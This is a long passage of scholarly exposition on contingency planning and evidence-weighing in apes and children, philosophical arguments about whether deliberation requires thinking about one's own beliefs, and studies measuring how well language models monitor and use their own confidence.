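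In *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024) review their experiments with five chimpanzees, five orangutans and four monkeys. Three chimpanzees, one orangutan and one monkey covered both openings at some point without training. These five animals then went back to covering only one. They were evidently physically able to cover both, but did not seem to realise that doing so would always work.

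In 2018 Lambert and Osvath tested whether chimpanzees simply find it awkward to cover two openings. The apes covered both openings on 24.4 per cent of trials when two rewards fell at once through parallel tubes, but on only 3.4 per cent when a single reward fell through one tube or the other. Three apes eventually learned to cover both openings almost every time when two rewards fell, but in a further experiment with a single reward they did so on only 17 to 58 per cent of trials. Some of the difficulty may be physical, but that does not explain why the apes covered both openings so much less often when only one reward would fall.

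In an experiment published in 2023, Jan Engelmann and colleagues reduced the physical difficulty. Sixteen chimpanzees first learned to steady two platforms that held food. An experimenter then dropped a stone through a tube, and the stone would tip the food off any platform it hit that wasn't being steadied. In the test condition, the tube forked and had an opening above each platform. In the control condition, a straight tube led to only one platform. A chimpanzee that understood the danger should have held both platforms when the tube was forked and only the one under the tube when it was straight. The chimpanzees held both on 72 per cent of trials with the forked tube and 49 per cent with the straight one.

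Redshaw and Suddendorf have two objections. First, the chimpanzees held both platforms on half the trials even when only one was in danger, so working out the possibilities doesn't explain why they did it there. They held both 23 percentage points more often under the forked tube, but this could be because the second opening drew their attention to the second platform. They might have wanted the food on the left and the food on the right without ever thinking that the stone would hit one platform or the other. Second, on their first trials, eight of the sixteen chimpanzees held both platforms under the forked tube and seven did under the straight one, so they could have learned to hold both under the forked tube after losing food there.

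In their reply, Engelmann and colleagues concede that the number of tubes could have affected the results. But they point to an earlier study in which chimpanzees stopped searching once they had found a reward in the first of two boxes. If the apes had wanted the contents of both boxes, they should have searched the second too. Engelmann and colleagues also argue that the original task combines two problems. An ape has to realise that the reward may come out on either side and then invent a way of dealing with this, so an ape that fails may have solved only the first problem.

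Newer experiments have not settled the matter. In *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task in great apes* (2025), apes had to find food among four cups by excluding one possibility. One orangutan succeeded in both versions of the task, but performance fell when the researchers added control trials. Hope and colleagues gave twelve Asian elephants a forked tube whose two openings they could cover by scooping with the trunk. Eight did so at least once, but only one, Nammei, did so regularly, on 89 of her 299 solo trials. With that much practice, she could have found a movement that worked without understanding why.

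### Children's predictions and their false beliefs

If contingency planning requires metarepresentation, children who cannot yet understand false beliefs should not be able to do it. Both abilities appear at about age four, but this is weak evidence for the claim because children learn many unrelated things at about that age. A better test is whether the same children succeed at both.

Schidelko and colleagues tested this with 395 children in four studies. In the first, 120 children between three and eight had to help a monkey catch a falling banana by choosing the one place where a banana was certain to land. They also took the false-belief test about a moved object. Of the four-year-olds, 95 per cent passed the false-belief task but only 50 per cent passed the banana task. The correlation between the two tasks, adjusted for age, was −0.03. This is weak evidence that the two abilities are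 unrelated, because nearly all the children over three passed the false-belief task, and a test that almost everyone passes cannot correlate strongly with anything.

A second study avoided this problem by testing 92 three- and four-year-olds, many of whom still failed the false-belief task. Each child saw one red stone go into a forked tube and another into a straight tube, and had to place a toy truck where it would be sure to catch one. The correlation between the two tasks was 0.13 and not statistically significant. With this many children, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.08 to 0.33, so a strong connection is unlikely unless the tasks measured the children's abilities poorly. Schidelko and colleagues mention several ways this could have happened. For instance, a child might fail the truck task because she is bad at predicting how objects fall.

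In the truck task, three-year-olds were right 52 per cent of the time, but would have been right only a third of the time if they had chosen among the three openings at random. This suggests that some of them imagined the stone coming out of one side of the forked tube and took this for a fact. A child who does this will see two equally good places for the truck and be right half the time. She may not understand that what she imagines could be false, as the metarepresentational account implies, or she may simply not understand that the stone could come out of either side.

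An experiment by Elizabeth Robinson and colleagues (2006) helps to separate these explanations. Children between four and six had to mark the doors through which a block might come. They tended to mark both doors when nobody had yet determined which one it would be, but only one when the block was already behind a door and they did not know which. So they tended to prepare for an open future, but not to allow for their own ignorance of something already settled. We would expect this if it is easier to think that something may go either way than to think that one may be wrong.

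### Planning for one outcome and for several

Julia's five keys and the hunter's broken branch each lead to a single outcome. Such a planner must represent things that are not yet so and keep them apart from facts, but the experiments give no reason to think that she must also represent her own representations. Suddendorf accepts this for simple planning, and Bogdan allowed that apes and young children may plan without metamentation. The birds and apes that saved food and tools were also planning in this simple way, if they were planning at all.

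Researchers still disagree about contingency planning, partly because they disagree about what counts as representing two possibilities. Redshaw notes that cells in a rat's hippocampus can switch rapidly between representing two paths the animal might take. He thinks such activity might help an animal choose between alternatives without understanding that one excludes the other. An ape may likewise represent a stone falling to the left and a stone falling to the right without connecting the two as possible outcomes of one event. If so, both sides in the chimpanzee dispute could be partly right.

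A fairer version of the chimpanzees' task would use the forked tube in both conditions, with one arm visibly blocked in the control, so that both platforms always had an opening above them. If apes held both platforms only when both arms were clear, they would be responding to where the stone could go. This would be good evidence of contingency planning, but only of thoughts about the stone. To test whether apes think about their own knowledge, researchers would do better to adapt Robinson's second case, in which the outcome is settled but hidden. A program could handle that case too, by giving each door a probability of one half, but the children's difficulty with it suggests that people do not start out reasoning that way.

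## Whether deliberation requires thinking about one's beliefs and desires

In most experiments on planning, the goal is fixed from the start. The child wants to catch the banana, and the ape wants the food. People who deliberate often have to settle their goals as well. The woman with two job offers must decide how much a higher salary matters compared with living near her friends, and some philosophers think she cannot do so without thinking about her own mind. We can put their reasoning in three premises:

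1. To deliberate is to weigh reasons, not merely to follow the strongest impulse.
2. To weigh reasons is to treat one's beliefs and desires as states that may deserve little weight or none.
3. Nobody can treat a belief or desire in this way without representing it as a belief or desire.

If the premises are true, a creature that cannot think about its own beliefs and desires cannot deliberate, however well it plans.

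### What Lehrer, Korsgaard, Burge and Frankfurt claimed

Keith Lehrer, whose essays in *Metamind* tie rationality to thoughts about thoughts, comes closest to making the whole argument. In his view, beliefs and desires arise in a person without her choosing them, and she can then evaluate them. She accepts what she believes if she evaluates the belief favourably, with the aim of reaching truth and avoiding error, and she has a preference if she evaluates a desire favourably. The woman may find herself believing that the new city is dangerous because she has seen it in so many crime films, yet refuse to accept this when she makes her choice.

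Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that people can turn their attention to their own mental activities and step back from them. An animal that wants something goes after it, whereas a person can notice that she wants it and ask whether that is a reason to act. On Korsgaard's view, the desire gives her a reason only if she can endorse it on reflection. This amounts to a defence of the first two premises. The third then needs little support, since a person who steps back from a desire has already noticed that she has it.

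Tyler Burge makes a narrower claim about critical reasoning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* describes as reasoning in which a person is aware of her reasons as reasons. To judge whether her thoughts are good reasons, she must know what those thoughts are. But Burge allows that animals and young children reason without appreciating their reasons as reasons, and that adults often do too. His argument therefore supports the third premise only for people who are already examining their own reasoning.

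Harry Frankfurt's work offers less support than one might think for the view that deliberation requires thinking about one's own desires. In a 1971 essay, he argued that what makes someone a person is having second-order desires about which of her desires should move her to act. An addict, for example, may want his craving for the drug not to move him to act. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who has the same craving but does not care whether he acts on it. Frankfurt thought that second-order desires were also necessary for free will, but not for all deliberation, since he says that a wanton may reason and deliberate about how to get what he wants.

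### Weighing facts instead of attitudes

Suppose the woman learns that the job near her friends would keep her travelling five days a week. Being near her friends is now a much weaker reason to take the job. She has reduced the weight of a reason, as a deliberator should, by thinking only about the job and her friends. She wants company as much as before, but she need not have thought about that desire. Premise 2 assumes that people weigh their beliefs and desires, but they often weigh facts instead.

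Several philosophers call belief "transparent", their word for Evans's idea that people find out what they believe by looking at the world. Richard Moran built on this idea in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) by connecting people's knowledge of their own attitudes with their ability to make up their minds by considering reasons. In 2005, Nishi Shah and David Velleman described the same feature in deliberation about belief, where the question whether to believe something gives way to the question whether it is true. For example, if the woman asks herself whether she should believe that the commute is short, she will try to find out whether it is short, perhaps by checking a timetable.

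Something similar may hold for desires. Darwall (2003), in *Desires, Reasons, and Causes*, discusses Jonathan Dancy's radical claim that the fact that one desires something is never a normative reason, meaning a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Dancy is right, the woman should ask what is good about having the money, not how much weight her wish for it deserves. The objection to premise 2 requires only the weaker claim that people *can* deliberate without counting their desires among their reasons.

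Transparency does not remove all thought about belief, however. Shah and Velleman think the question whether to believe something gives way to the question whether it is true because anyone who has the concept of belief understands that truth is the standard for belief. On their account, a person who asks what to believe is using that concept. They distinguish her from someone who simply asks how long the commute is. The second person also forms a belief by weighing evidence, but does not need the concept of belief to do so.

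Moran discusses attitudes that people cannot discover just by looking at the facts that would justify them. A woman in psychoanalysis might come to think, on her analyst's evidence, that she resents her brother. If she considers only how he has treated her, she may find nothing to resent and conclude that she feels no resentment. To discover it, she has to look at her own behaviour, such as how often she forgets his birthday. People sometimes do have to consider their own attitudes when they deliberate. Someone's strong wish to live by the sea may be a good reason for her not to take a job inland, because the wish will not go away and she will be unhappy there. Her desire is then one of the facts she weighs, though it is not in many other decisions.

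### Thinking about what supports what

A defender of the argument may reply that a person who weighs evidence must at least consider whether it is *good* evidence. When the woman corrected her 25-minute estimate for the commute, she thought about her belief and the evidence for it, a single journey at noon.

Christopher Peacocke, replying to Burge in 1996, argued that much of this criticism requires no thoughts about one's own attitudes. A person can consider whether one proposition supports another without considering whether she believes either. Peacocke calls this second-tier thought, to distinguish it from thinking about the world without considering such relations. The woman could think, "That the noon train took 25 minutes doesn't show that the eight o'clock train will." She would then have found the flaw in her reasoning without attributing any belief to herself. She might not even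 need thoughts about propositions, because the thought "noon trains are a poor guide to rush-hour trains" is about trains.

Burge's account suggests an answer. He thinks that a full critical reasoner must recognise reasons as bearing directly on her own attitudes, which she is responsible for changing. Evaluating reasoning in the abstract does not guarantee this. Suppose the woman reads in a logic book that one journey at noon is poor evidence about the rush hour. She may agree and still believe that her own commute will be short, because it does not occur to her that *she* has reasoned in this way.

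The gap is real, but people can usually cross it without thinking about themselves. When the woman remembers how crowded the eight o'clock train is, she raises her estimate at once, without first having to conclude that she holds an estimate and is obliged to revise it. Self-attribution becomes useful when she has lost track of how she arrived at a belief, so that new information about trains no longer prompts her to revise it. She then has to ask, "Why did I think it was 25 minutes?" Burge has therefore identified an ability that makes deliberation more thorough, but this does not show that someone who lacks it cannot weigh reasons.

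### How chimpanzees respond when their evidence fails

Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, proposed a way to test whether animals can assess their evidence. A gazelle that hears a rustle near a waterhole stops believing that it is safe to drink there and runs. The rustle is an overriding defeater, evidence that a belief is false. An undermining defeater gives a reason to drop a belief without giving a reason to believe the opposite. If someone who has told us that it is raining turns out to be unreliable, we lose our reason to believe that it is raining but gain no reason to believe that it is dry. Melis and Monsó argue that an animal can respond properly to an undermining defeater only if it picks out something as evidence and judges it likely to mislead, the two features of reflection that they take from Korsgaard's later work.

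Schleihauf and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees Rationally Revise Their Beliefs*, tested this at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. In their first experiments, they hid a piece of apple in one of two boxes. A chimpanzee received a clue about one box and chose, then received a clue about the other box and chose again. One clue was strong, such as a view of the apple, and the other was weak, such as the sound of something rattling. According to a later conference abstract, *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), the 15 chimpanzees changed their choice significantly more often when the weak clue came first, in two experiments (χ² = 14.03 and 20.52, where χ² measures how far the results differ from those expected if order made no difference).

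ScienceAlert describes two further experiments. In one, the researchers added a third box, about which the chimpanzees had no evidence, and then took away the box with the strong evidence. The chimpanzees mostly chose the box with weak evidence over the box with none, so they had not forgotten the weaker clue. In the other, the researchers rattled the same piece of food a second time or let the chimpanzees hear another piece drop into the box. The chimpanzees were more inclined to choose the box when the second sound gave them new information. Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* (2025) reports that they made the rational choice two or three times as often as the alternative across the whole study.

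These results show that chimpanzees weigh evidence, but an animal could do this just by expecting food more strongly in one place than in another. The most important experiment therefore tested what 22 chimpanzees did when their original evidence failed:

- In the visual version, a chimpanzee saw food through blurry glass and chose that box. The experimenter then revealed a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it. In the control condition, the screen was fully transparent, so the chimpanzee still had good reason to expect the apple.
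- In the version with sound, the chimpanzee chose a box that rattled. The experimenter then revealed a stone, which could have made the noise. In the control condition she revealed a leaf, which could not.

The chimpanzees switched to the other box significantly more often when they saw the picture or the stone (χ² = 16.27, *p* < 0.001). The effect did not differ detectably between sight and sound (χ² = 0.11, *p* = 0.743). The leaf control rules out the possibility that the apes switched whenever the experimenter produced something unexpected.

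Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that this behaviour is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection. Hanna Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that reflective responsiveness means being aware of why one holds a belief, and that the chimpanzees' change of mind is evidence that they have this capacity. Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved, agreed that the animals have a complex awareness but was agnostic about its content, since they may think mainly in pictures.

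In *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons* (2026), the philosopher Martin Niederl and the biologist Zsófia Virányi doubt that the experiment tested undermining evidence. They say that the new information overrides the old. A chimpanzee might assume that each box holds only one thing. If the first box holds a stone, the apple must then be in the second, so the chimpanzee has ordinary evidence about where the apple is.

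Even if the evidence only undermines, a calculation about apples and stones is enough to explain a change of mind. Suppose the apple is equally likely to be in either box, and the first box also has a stone in it one time in ten, wherever the apple is. Apples and stones both rattle. When the first box rattles, the probability that it contains the apple rises from 0.5 to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91.

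Once the chimpanzee sees a stone there, the noise is no longer evidence of an apple, and the probability of an apple falls back to 0.5. A leaf makes no noise, so seeing one leaves the probability at 0.91. This reproduces the difference between the two conditions by representing only apples, stones, leaves and noises. Engelmann (2025) himself wrote that chimpanzees explicitly represent the "evidential relation", which he described as the causal connection between evidence and hypothesis. Here, that connection is that an apple causes a rattle, which is a fact about apples.

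Niederl and Virányi also criticise such research more broadly. Melis and Monsó had cited an experiment in which a person pointed dogs to food correctly, then misleadingly, then correctly again. The dogs tended to ignore her pointing in the last phase but follow a new person's. They may have judged the first person unreliable, but they had also gone to an empty container several times after she pointed, which could have weakened their association between her pointing and food. Niederl and Virányi call this the acquisition problem. When an animal learns that a source is bad through repeated disappointment, its frustration explains its behaviour just as well as a judgement about the source does. They think much the same criticism applies to the chimpanzees.

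Two newer studies show how hard it is to find a clear judgement about a source. *Nonverbal Rationality?* (2025) tested two-year-old children, dogs and pigs with informants who used three different actions to indicate where a reward was. Some informants were reliable, and others were right only half the time. All three groups responded unselectively to the unreliability, though to different degrees. *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* (2025) found that adults respond selectively, depending on how strong the counterevidence is, but notes that in daily life they often form and revise beliefs without consciously assessing their reasons.

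Other evidence from apes fits both interpretations. In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* (2022), O'Madagain and colleagues gave apes two equally strong but conflicting views of food through windows, one of them distorted by a lens. The apes looked again before choosing, and checked first in the place they had originally favoured. The researchers infer that the apes knew what they believed and were examining their reasons for it. Melis and Monsó, who are sympathetic to animal rationality, reply that the apes could have weighed the two views without thinking about the evidence itself. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (2024), Jones and Call found that chimpanzees more often swapped their chosen cup for a smaller but certain reward when they had not seen where the food went. The chimpanzees may have realised that their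 guess could be wrong, or only that the cup could be empty.

The conference abstract adds an experiment in which a competitor chose the opposite box. Chimpanzees changed their minds more often when they had no evidence and the competitor had strong evidence than when they had strong evidence and the competitor had none. A chimpanzee that compares its own grounds with another's would be doing something close to what Burge has in mind. But the result was only just significant (*z* = 2.02, *p* = 0.043), and a chimpanzee that has not looked inside a box might simply follow others that have.

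Melis and Monsó distinguish assessing evidence from thinking about thoughts, and suggest that an animal might do the first without the second. If the chimpanzees did so, they weighed reasons and discounted bad ones without thinking about their own thoughts, and premise 3 is false for them. If they did represent their beliefs as beliefs, this case is not a counterexample to the argument from weighing, but the ability is not restricted to creatures with language. We cannot yet tell from the experiments which is true.

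Niederl and Virányi suggest a design that avoids the acquisition problem. An animal can reach food through a clear or an opaque tunnel, and the opacity matters only when a competitor is watching. The animal would learn about the tunnels, the food and the competitor separately, so its first choice with all three present could not be a learned habit. This is a good test of whether animals notice how one fact changes the weight of another. The woman noticed such a change when she learned about the travelling, and she did not have to think about her beliefs or desires to do so.

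### Whether every reason needs checking

Hilary Kornblith makes a more general case in *On Reflection* (2012), which Smithies, in *Reflection On*, describes as a criticism of a chronic tendency in philosophy to exaggerate reflection's significance. The book's main argument is a regress. Suppose the woman may not rely on her wish for money until she has checked it. She checks it and concludes that she wants the money mainly because her brother earns that much. This conclusion is a belief, and it could be wrong. If she has to check every attitude before relying on it, she has to check this belief too, and then the belief with which she checks it, and so on.

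She might instead rely on her belief about her motives without checking it. But then it is unclear why she could not have relied on her beliefs about the jobs in the same way, since a belief is no more trustworthy just because it is about another belief.

Korsgaard thinks reflection can end with a person's conception of who she is. Burge requires only that a critical reasoner can normally review her reasons, not that she always does. Smithies defends a similar idea about justified belief, which he takes to be belief that would survive ideal reflection, whether or not anyone reflects this way. A person can meet conditions like Burge's and Smithies's without reflecting, so they do not lead to a regress. For the same reason, they do not show that everyone who weighs reasons is thinking about her own mind.

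Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder found a related regress in deliberation. People deliberate voluntarily and for reasons. The woman sits down to think on Saturday because she must answer both employers by Monday. If she could respond to a reason only by deliberating about it, she would first have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and she would never begin. The same would happen to a planner who had to decide how to make every decision. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that people must be able to think and act for reasons through processes that are neither deliberate nor voluntary.

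This undermines premise 1's contrast between weighing reasons and following the strongest impulse, because a person can also respond to a reason without weighing it. When the woman brakes because a child has run into the road, she acts for a very good reason without deliberating. The same thing happens within deliberation when she lets her friends count for more than the extra pay without deliberating about whether to do so. Arpaly and Schroeder's argument leaves open whether deliberation sometimes contains second-order thoughts, but it shows that people's ability to respond to reasons cannot come entirely from such thoughts if having them is a further act of deliberation.

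Kornblith also argues that reflection often fails to correct mistakes. Research on people's explanations of their own choices supports him. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers judged which of four pairs of stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. A shopper who carefully examined her reasons would probably have become more confident without choosing any better.

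This evidence is about how well people reflect. It does little to settle whether they can deliberate without reflecting, because deliberation may require reflection even if people often reflect badly. It counts more heavily against the weaker claim that people deliberate better whenever they examine their motives. The woman's theory about her brother may be as wrong as the shoppers' explanations, and if so, she would do better to think about what the money could buy.

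### Distrusting one's own conclusion

Most of the woman's weekend survives if we remove every thought about her own mind:

| What she does | Whether she could do it by thinking only about the world |
|---|---|
| Compares the pay with living near her friends | Yes. Both are facts about the jobs. |
| Gives less weight to living near her friends because the job involves constant travel | Yes. One fact about the job makes another less important. |
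| Corrects her estimate of the commute | Yes. Noon trains are a poor guide to the rush hour. |
| Gives no weight to earning as much as her brother | Mostly. She can ask what good it would do her to match him, but she may first have to notice that this is what attracts her. |
| Distrusts her conclusion because she was tired when she reached it | No. |

The last case differs from the others because her tiredness is not evidence about either job. Suppose she identifies the job that will suit her better 80 per cent of the time when she is rested, but only 60 per cent when she is exhausted. Suppose also that neither job was more likely to be better beforehand, and that she is equally prone to mistake either job for the better one. At midnight on Saturday, after going over everything, she concludes that the job in the new city is better. She should be 80 per cent confident in this conclusion if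 she is rested but only 60 per cent if she is exhausted, even though the jobs and her information about them are the same in both cases.

If choosing the better job is worth 5,000 pounds more to her than choosing the worse one, deciding after a night's sleep instead of now gains her (0.8 − 0.6) × 5,000 = 1,000 pounds on average. She should wait unless the delay costs more than that. The calculation is like the one for checking traffic on a route, except that here the uncertainty is about her own judgement.

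She cannot solve the problem by looking at the jobs again, because at midnight she would be using the same tired judgement and would probably reach the same conclusion. Transparency fails her here because it directs her attention from her belief to the facts, which she will misjudge while she is tired.

She could get some of the benefit without thinking about her judgement. She might follow a rule never to accept a job after ten at night, or feel so weary that she puts the letters away. But a rule works only for situations that somebody has foreseen, and a feeling of difficulty works only if the bias produces one, which many biases do not. If the recruiter flattered her over an expensive lunch, the new city may seem delightful and the decision easy. To correct for this, she has to know that flattery affects her judgement and that it may have done so here. She is then representing her judgement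 as possibly wrong because of how she formed it, which is metarepresentation in the strict sense.

It seems more natural to say that she is deliberating throughout, since she is still trying to settle which job to take. On that description, premise 3 is correct for one kind of discounting. Premise 2 is still false as a general claim, because a person can weigh reasons well without ever having to discount anything in this way. One could instead say that she has stopped deliberating about the jobs and started managing herself. Then no part of deliberation would require thoughts about her own mind, but she would still need them to know when to trust the result.

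She can take this step without introspection. She can see from a clock that it is midnight, and a friend can tell her that she makes bad decisions when she is tired. This outside evidence may be better than introspection. Emily Pronin and colleagues reported in 2002 that people in their experiments rated themselves as less prone to common biases than the average American. If the woman searches her mind for signs that the lunch has swayed her, she may well find none. She will learn more by recalling how her earlier decisions turned out when someone had flattered her first.

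## How well language models monitor and control their own processing

Researchers can easily ask a language model thousands of questions with known answers and check whether it is more confident when it is right. They can also check whether it uses that confidence, for example by skipping questions it is likely to get wrong.

### Calibration and sensitivity

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches the model's accuracy, so that 70 per cent of the answers given with 70 per cent confidence are right. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses two imaginary models to show that a calibrated model can still lack metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 90 per cent and is right 90 per cent of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers.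 Model B gives its right answers a confidence of 95 per cent and its wrong answers 60 per cent, and is right 80 per cent of the time. Its average confidence is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88 per cent, so it is overconfident. But it has metacognitive sensitivity, so anyone who checks only the answers marked 60 per cent will catch every mistake.

Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence as a number, or they can calculate it from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Cacioli averages the logarithms of those probabilities. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the average is −0.51, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.6 per token. Stated numbers are much coarser, and Cacioli cites Dai's finding that more than 78 per cent of responses on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers.

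Token probabilities can distinguish right answers from wrong ones even if the model doesn't use those probabilities, just as a fever can indicate illness in someone who hasn't noticed it. Cacioli accepts this. He calls his measure one of fluency, and counts it as monitoring only in the sense that it carries information about whether the answer is correct.

### Why there are few reliable M-ratios

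An earlier version of Cacioli's paper gave M-ratios for four small models, but he has since withdrawn them. The M-ratio compares a person's confidence with her ability to tell two kinds of thing apart, such as dense and sparse patterns of dots. Answering an open question, such as which river runs through Vienna, doesn't involve telling two kinds of thing apart. Cacioli used right and wrong answers as the two kinds, so he calculated *d′* and meta-*d′* from the same table of confidence and correctness. This makes the ratio close to 1 however well the model monitors itself.

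He now uses a measure based on information. Before we know how confident a model was, we are uncertain whether its answer is right. The measure is the share of this uncertainty that the model's confidence removes:

*I*(correctness; confidence) / *H*(correctness)

Here *H* is the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, and *I* is the amount by which knowing the confidence reduces it. For Anna and Ben, who judged the patterns of dots equally well, the shares are about 9 and 2 per cent. These are low partly because each of them could only answer "sure" or "unsure", whereas Cacioli sorted the models' confidence into eight levels. He tested the models on two sets of factual questions:

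| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Uncertainty removed, TriviaQA | Uncertainty removed, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 47.8% | 30.0% | 14.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.0% | 20.6% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 58.4% | 26.3% | 15.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7% | 15.1% | 10.8% |

Cacioli had previously reported that less accurate models monitored themselves better. He then found that his scoring program had missed 53 per cent of one model's right answers and 26 per cent of another's, often because the answer was inside a longer sentence. After he corrected the scores, the rank correlation between accuracy and the new measure was −0.80 on TriviaQA and zero on Natural Questions. Four models are too few for either figure to mean much. He also describes Gemma-2 in the abstract as the least informative model on both datasets, although Mistral is lowest on Natural Questions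 in his table.

Two other results held after the correction. Confidence was least informative about science and technology in all four models. When Cacioli raised the temperature, which makes token choice more random, accuracy fell but the information in the confidence hardly changed in three of the four. A model's accuracy can therefore vary separately from how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

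*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives M-ratios of roughly 0.62 to 0.92 for newer models. These come from Dai's tests of stated confidence in several models, including GPT-5.2. Cacioli's objection would apply to any of these ratios based on answers to open questions. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends meta-*d′* wherever a task allows it, but notes that recent work has challenged the belief that the M-ratio is independent of the subject's performance and general level of confidence. Ranking models against people on these figures would be a mistake.

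*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with 36 engineers, doctoral students and high-school students. The best model slightly exceeded all three groups on an overall score for four kinds of awareness, but most models scored well below people on metacognition. The metacognition score is hard to interpret. Part of it measures calibration, on which Model A would get full marks. Another part is a questionnaire in which a model rates how well statements about thinking apply to itself, with no independent check on its ratings. In the remaining part, a model solves a problem and lists the conditions it used, but it might produce that list by rereading the problem.

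### What models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy

A model's confidence in a finished answer may come from inspecting that answer. Hampton ruled out this possibility with his monkeys by making them accept or decline a test before they saw it. Researchers can similarly ask a model to predict whether it will succeed before it attempts a task. According to Liu and colleagues, Barkan and colleagues found that leading models predicted their success better than chance, but their predictions did not improve as they became familiar with a task. Models trained to reason before answering predicted no better than others.

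Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten fairly small language models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the right option. The models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and modify them, and the questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic. The researchers added a small set of adjustable weights to each network, along with a probe, a formula that turns the network's final activations into a number between 0 and 1, and trained both to make the prediction. They tested the predictions on topics left out of the training.

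Before training, the models' stated estimates were almost unrelated to their accuracy (*r* = 0.04). Afterwards, the correlation was 0.73. Some of this gain may come from using a probe instead of asking for a number, since the researchers changed both at once. They were more interested in what the probe had learned to detect, and considered two possibilities. One was accuracy, the probability that the model gives to the right option. The other was output consistency, which is high when the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, right or wrong:

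consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*

Here *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities and *M* is the number of options. Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia, and gives Sydney 97 per cent and Canberra, Melbourne and Perth 1 per cent each. Its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88. If the model swapped the probabilities for Sydney and Canberra, its accuracy would rise to 0.97 but its consistency would stay the same. A probe that had learned to detect consistency would predict the same chance of success in both cases.

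On medical questions, the accuracy predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with its consistency (*r* = 0.94) than with its actual accuracy (*r* = 0.81). It never predicted an accuracy below chance (25 per cent), although it reliably chose the same wrong answer to many questions. On arithmetic, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (*r* = 0.99) than with consistency (*r* = 0.84). Most of the ten models showed the same pattern.

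This seems to be because the arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical ones covered new topics. When Yax and colleagues tested models trained on arithmetic with questions on science or medicine, the predictions followed consistency again. They also followed consistency more closely on questions that were further from the training data. During training, models learned to track consistency before they learned to track accuracy.

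Yax and colleagues call the tracking of consistency first-person metacognition and the tracking of accuracy third-person metacognition. A woman in a quiz might expect to be right because only one answer comes to mind, or expect to be wrong because she usually does badly on geography. A friend who had watched her play could also make the second prediction, but her record in geography would not help with a question about opera. The first kind of prediction works on any subject but fails whenever she is confidently wrong. If this is right, training of this kind will not generally teach a model to detect its confident mistakes.

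It is less clear whether the models were assessing their own knowledge or responding to surface signs of difficulty. In the middle of the network, the probe still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy, so it was not just detecting the finished answer. But the wording of a question, such as the name of a rare disease, may indicate how consistent a model's answers will be. Researchers could check this by training a different model to predict the first one's consistency from the same questions. If it did equally well, the first model would have no advantage from access to its own activations.

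### Two games that avoid self-report

The network that Yax and colleagues trained to predict its own accuracy could no longer answer the questions, so it could not act on its predictions. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether ordinary models use their confidence. He distrusted models' self-reports because models learn from text in which people describe their own minds. He therefore gave models choices that they could make well only by using information about themselves, as researchers do with animals.

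In his Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, and tries to get the team as many right answers as possible. It first sees the results of an earlier round, so it can learn how good the teammate is. Suppose the model would get 90 per cent of one half of the questions right and 30 per cent of the other half, while the teammate would get 60 per cent right on both halves. Each would score 60 per cent alone. If the model answers the half it is better at and delegates the rest, the team will score 75 per cent.

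Ackerman had already tested each model on the questions, so he could check whether it delegated the ones it had got wrong. A model might delegate these only because they looked hard, so he calculated the correlation between delegating a question and having got it wrong, controlling for signs of difficulty such as the question's topic, its length and, for some sets, how hard people rated it. Many of the 17 models he compared showed a significant correlation, but the highest was 0.3, and few showed one on all four question sets. When he used the spread of a model's probabilities in the first test instead of whether it had been right, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Models therefore used some information about their own uncertainty, though that uncertainty often predicted their mistakes poorly.

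Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above what either it or its teammate would have scored alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets. Some models rarely delegated, even when the teammate had been right every time in the earlier round. Others used misleading cues, and several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at those. These are failures of control, since a model can have useful information about its chances of answering correctly and still make the wrong choice.

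The game shares a weakness with the experiments on rats. If a language model must output either an answer or a token for "delegate", it might delegate by default whenever it has only a weak tendency toward each answer, as happens with declining in Smith's model. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which the model said only whether it would answer or delegate, so the options didn't include any of the answers themselves. Models could still succeed, which makes the simplest version of this explanation less likely, though weak tendencies to answer might still affect the choice earlier in the calculation.

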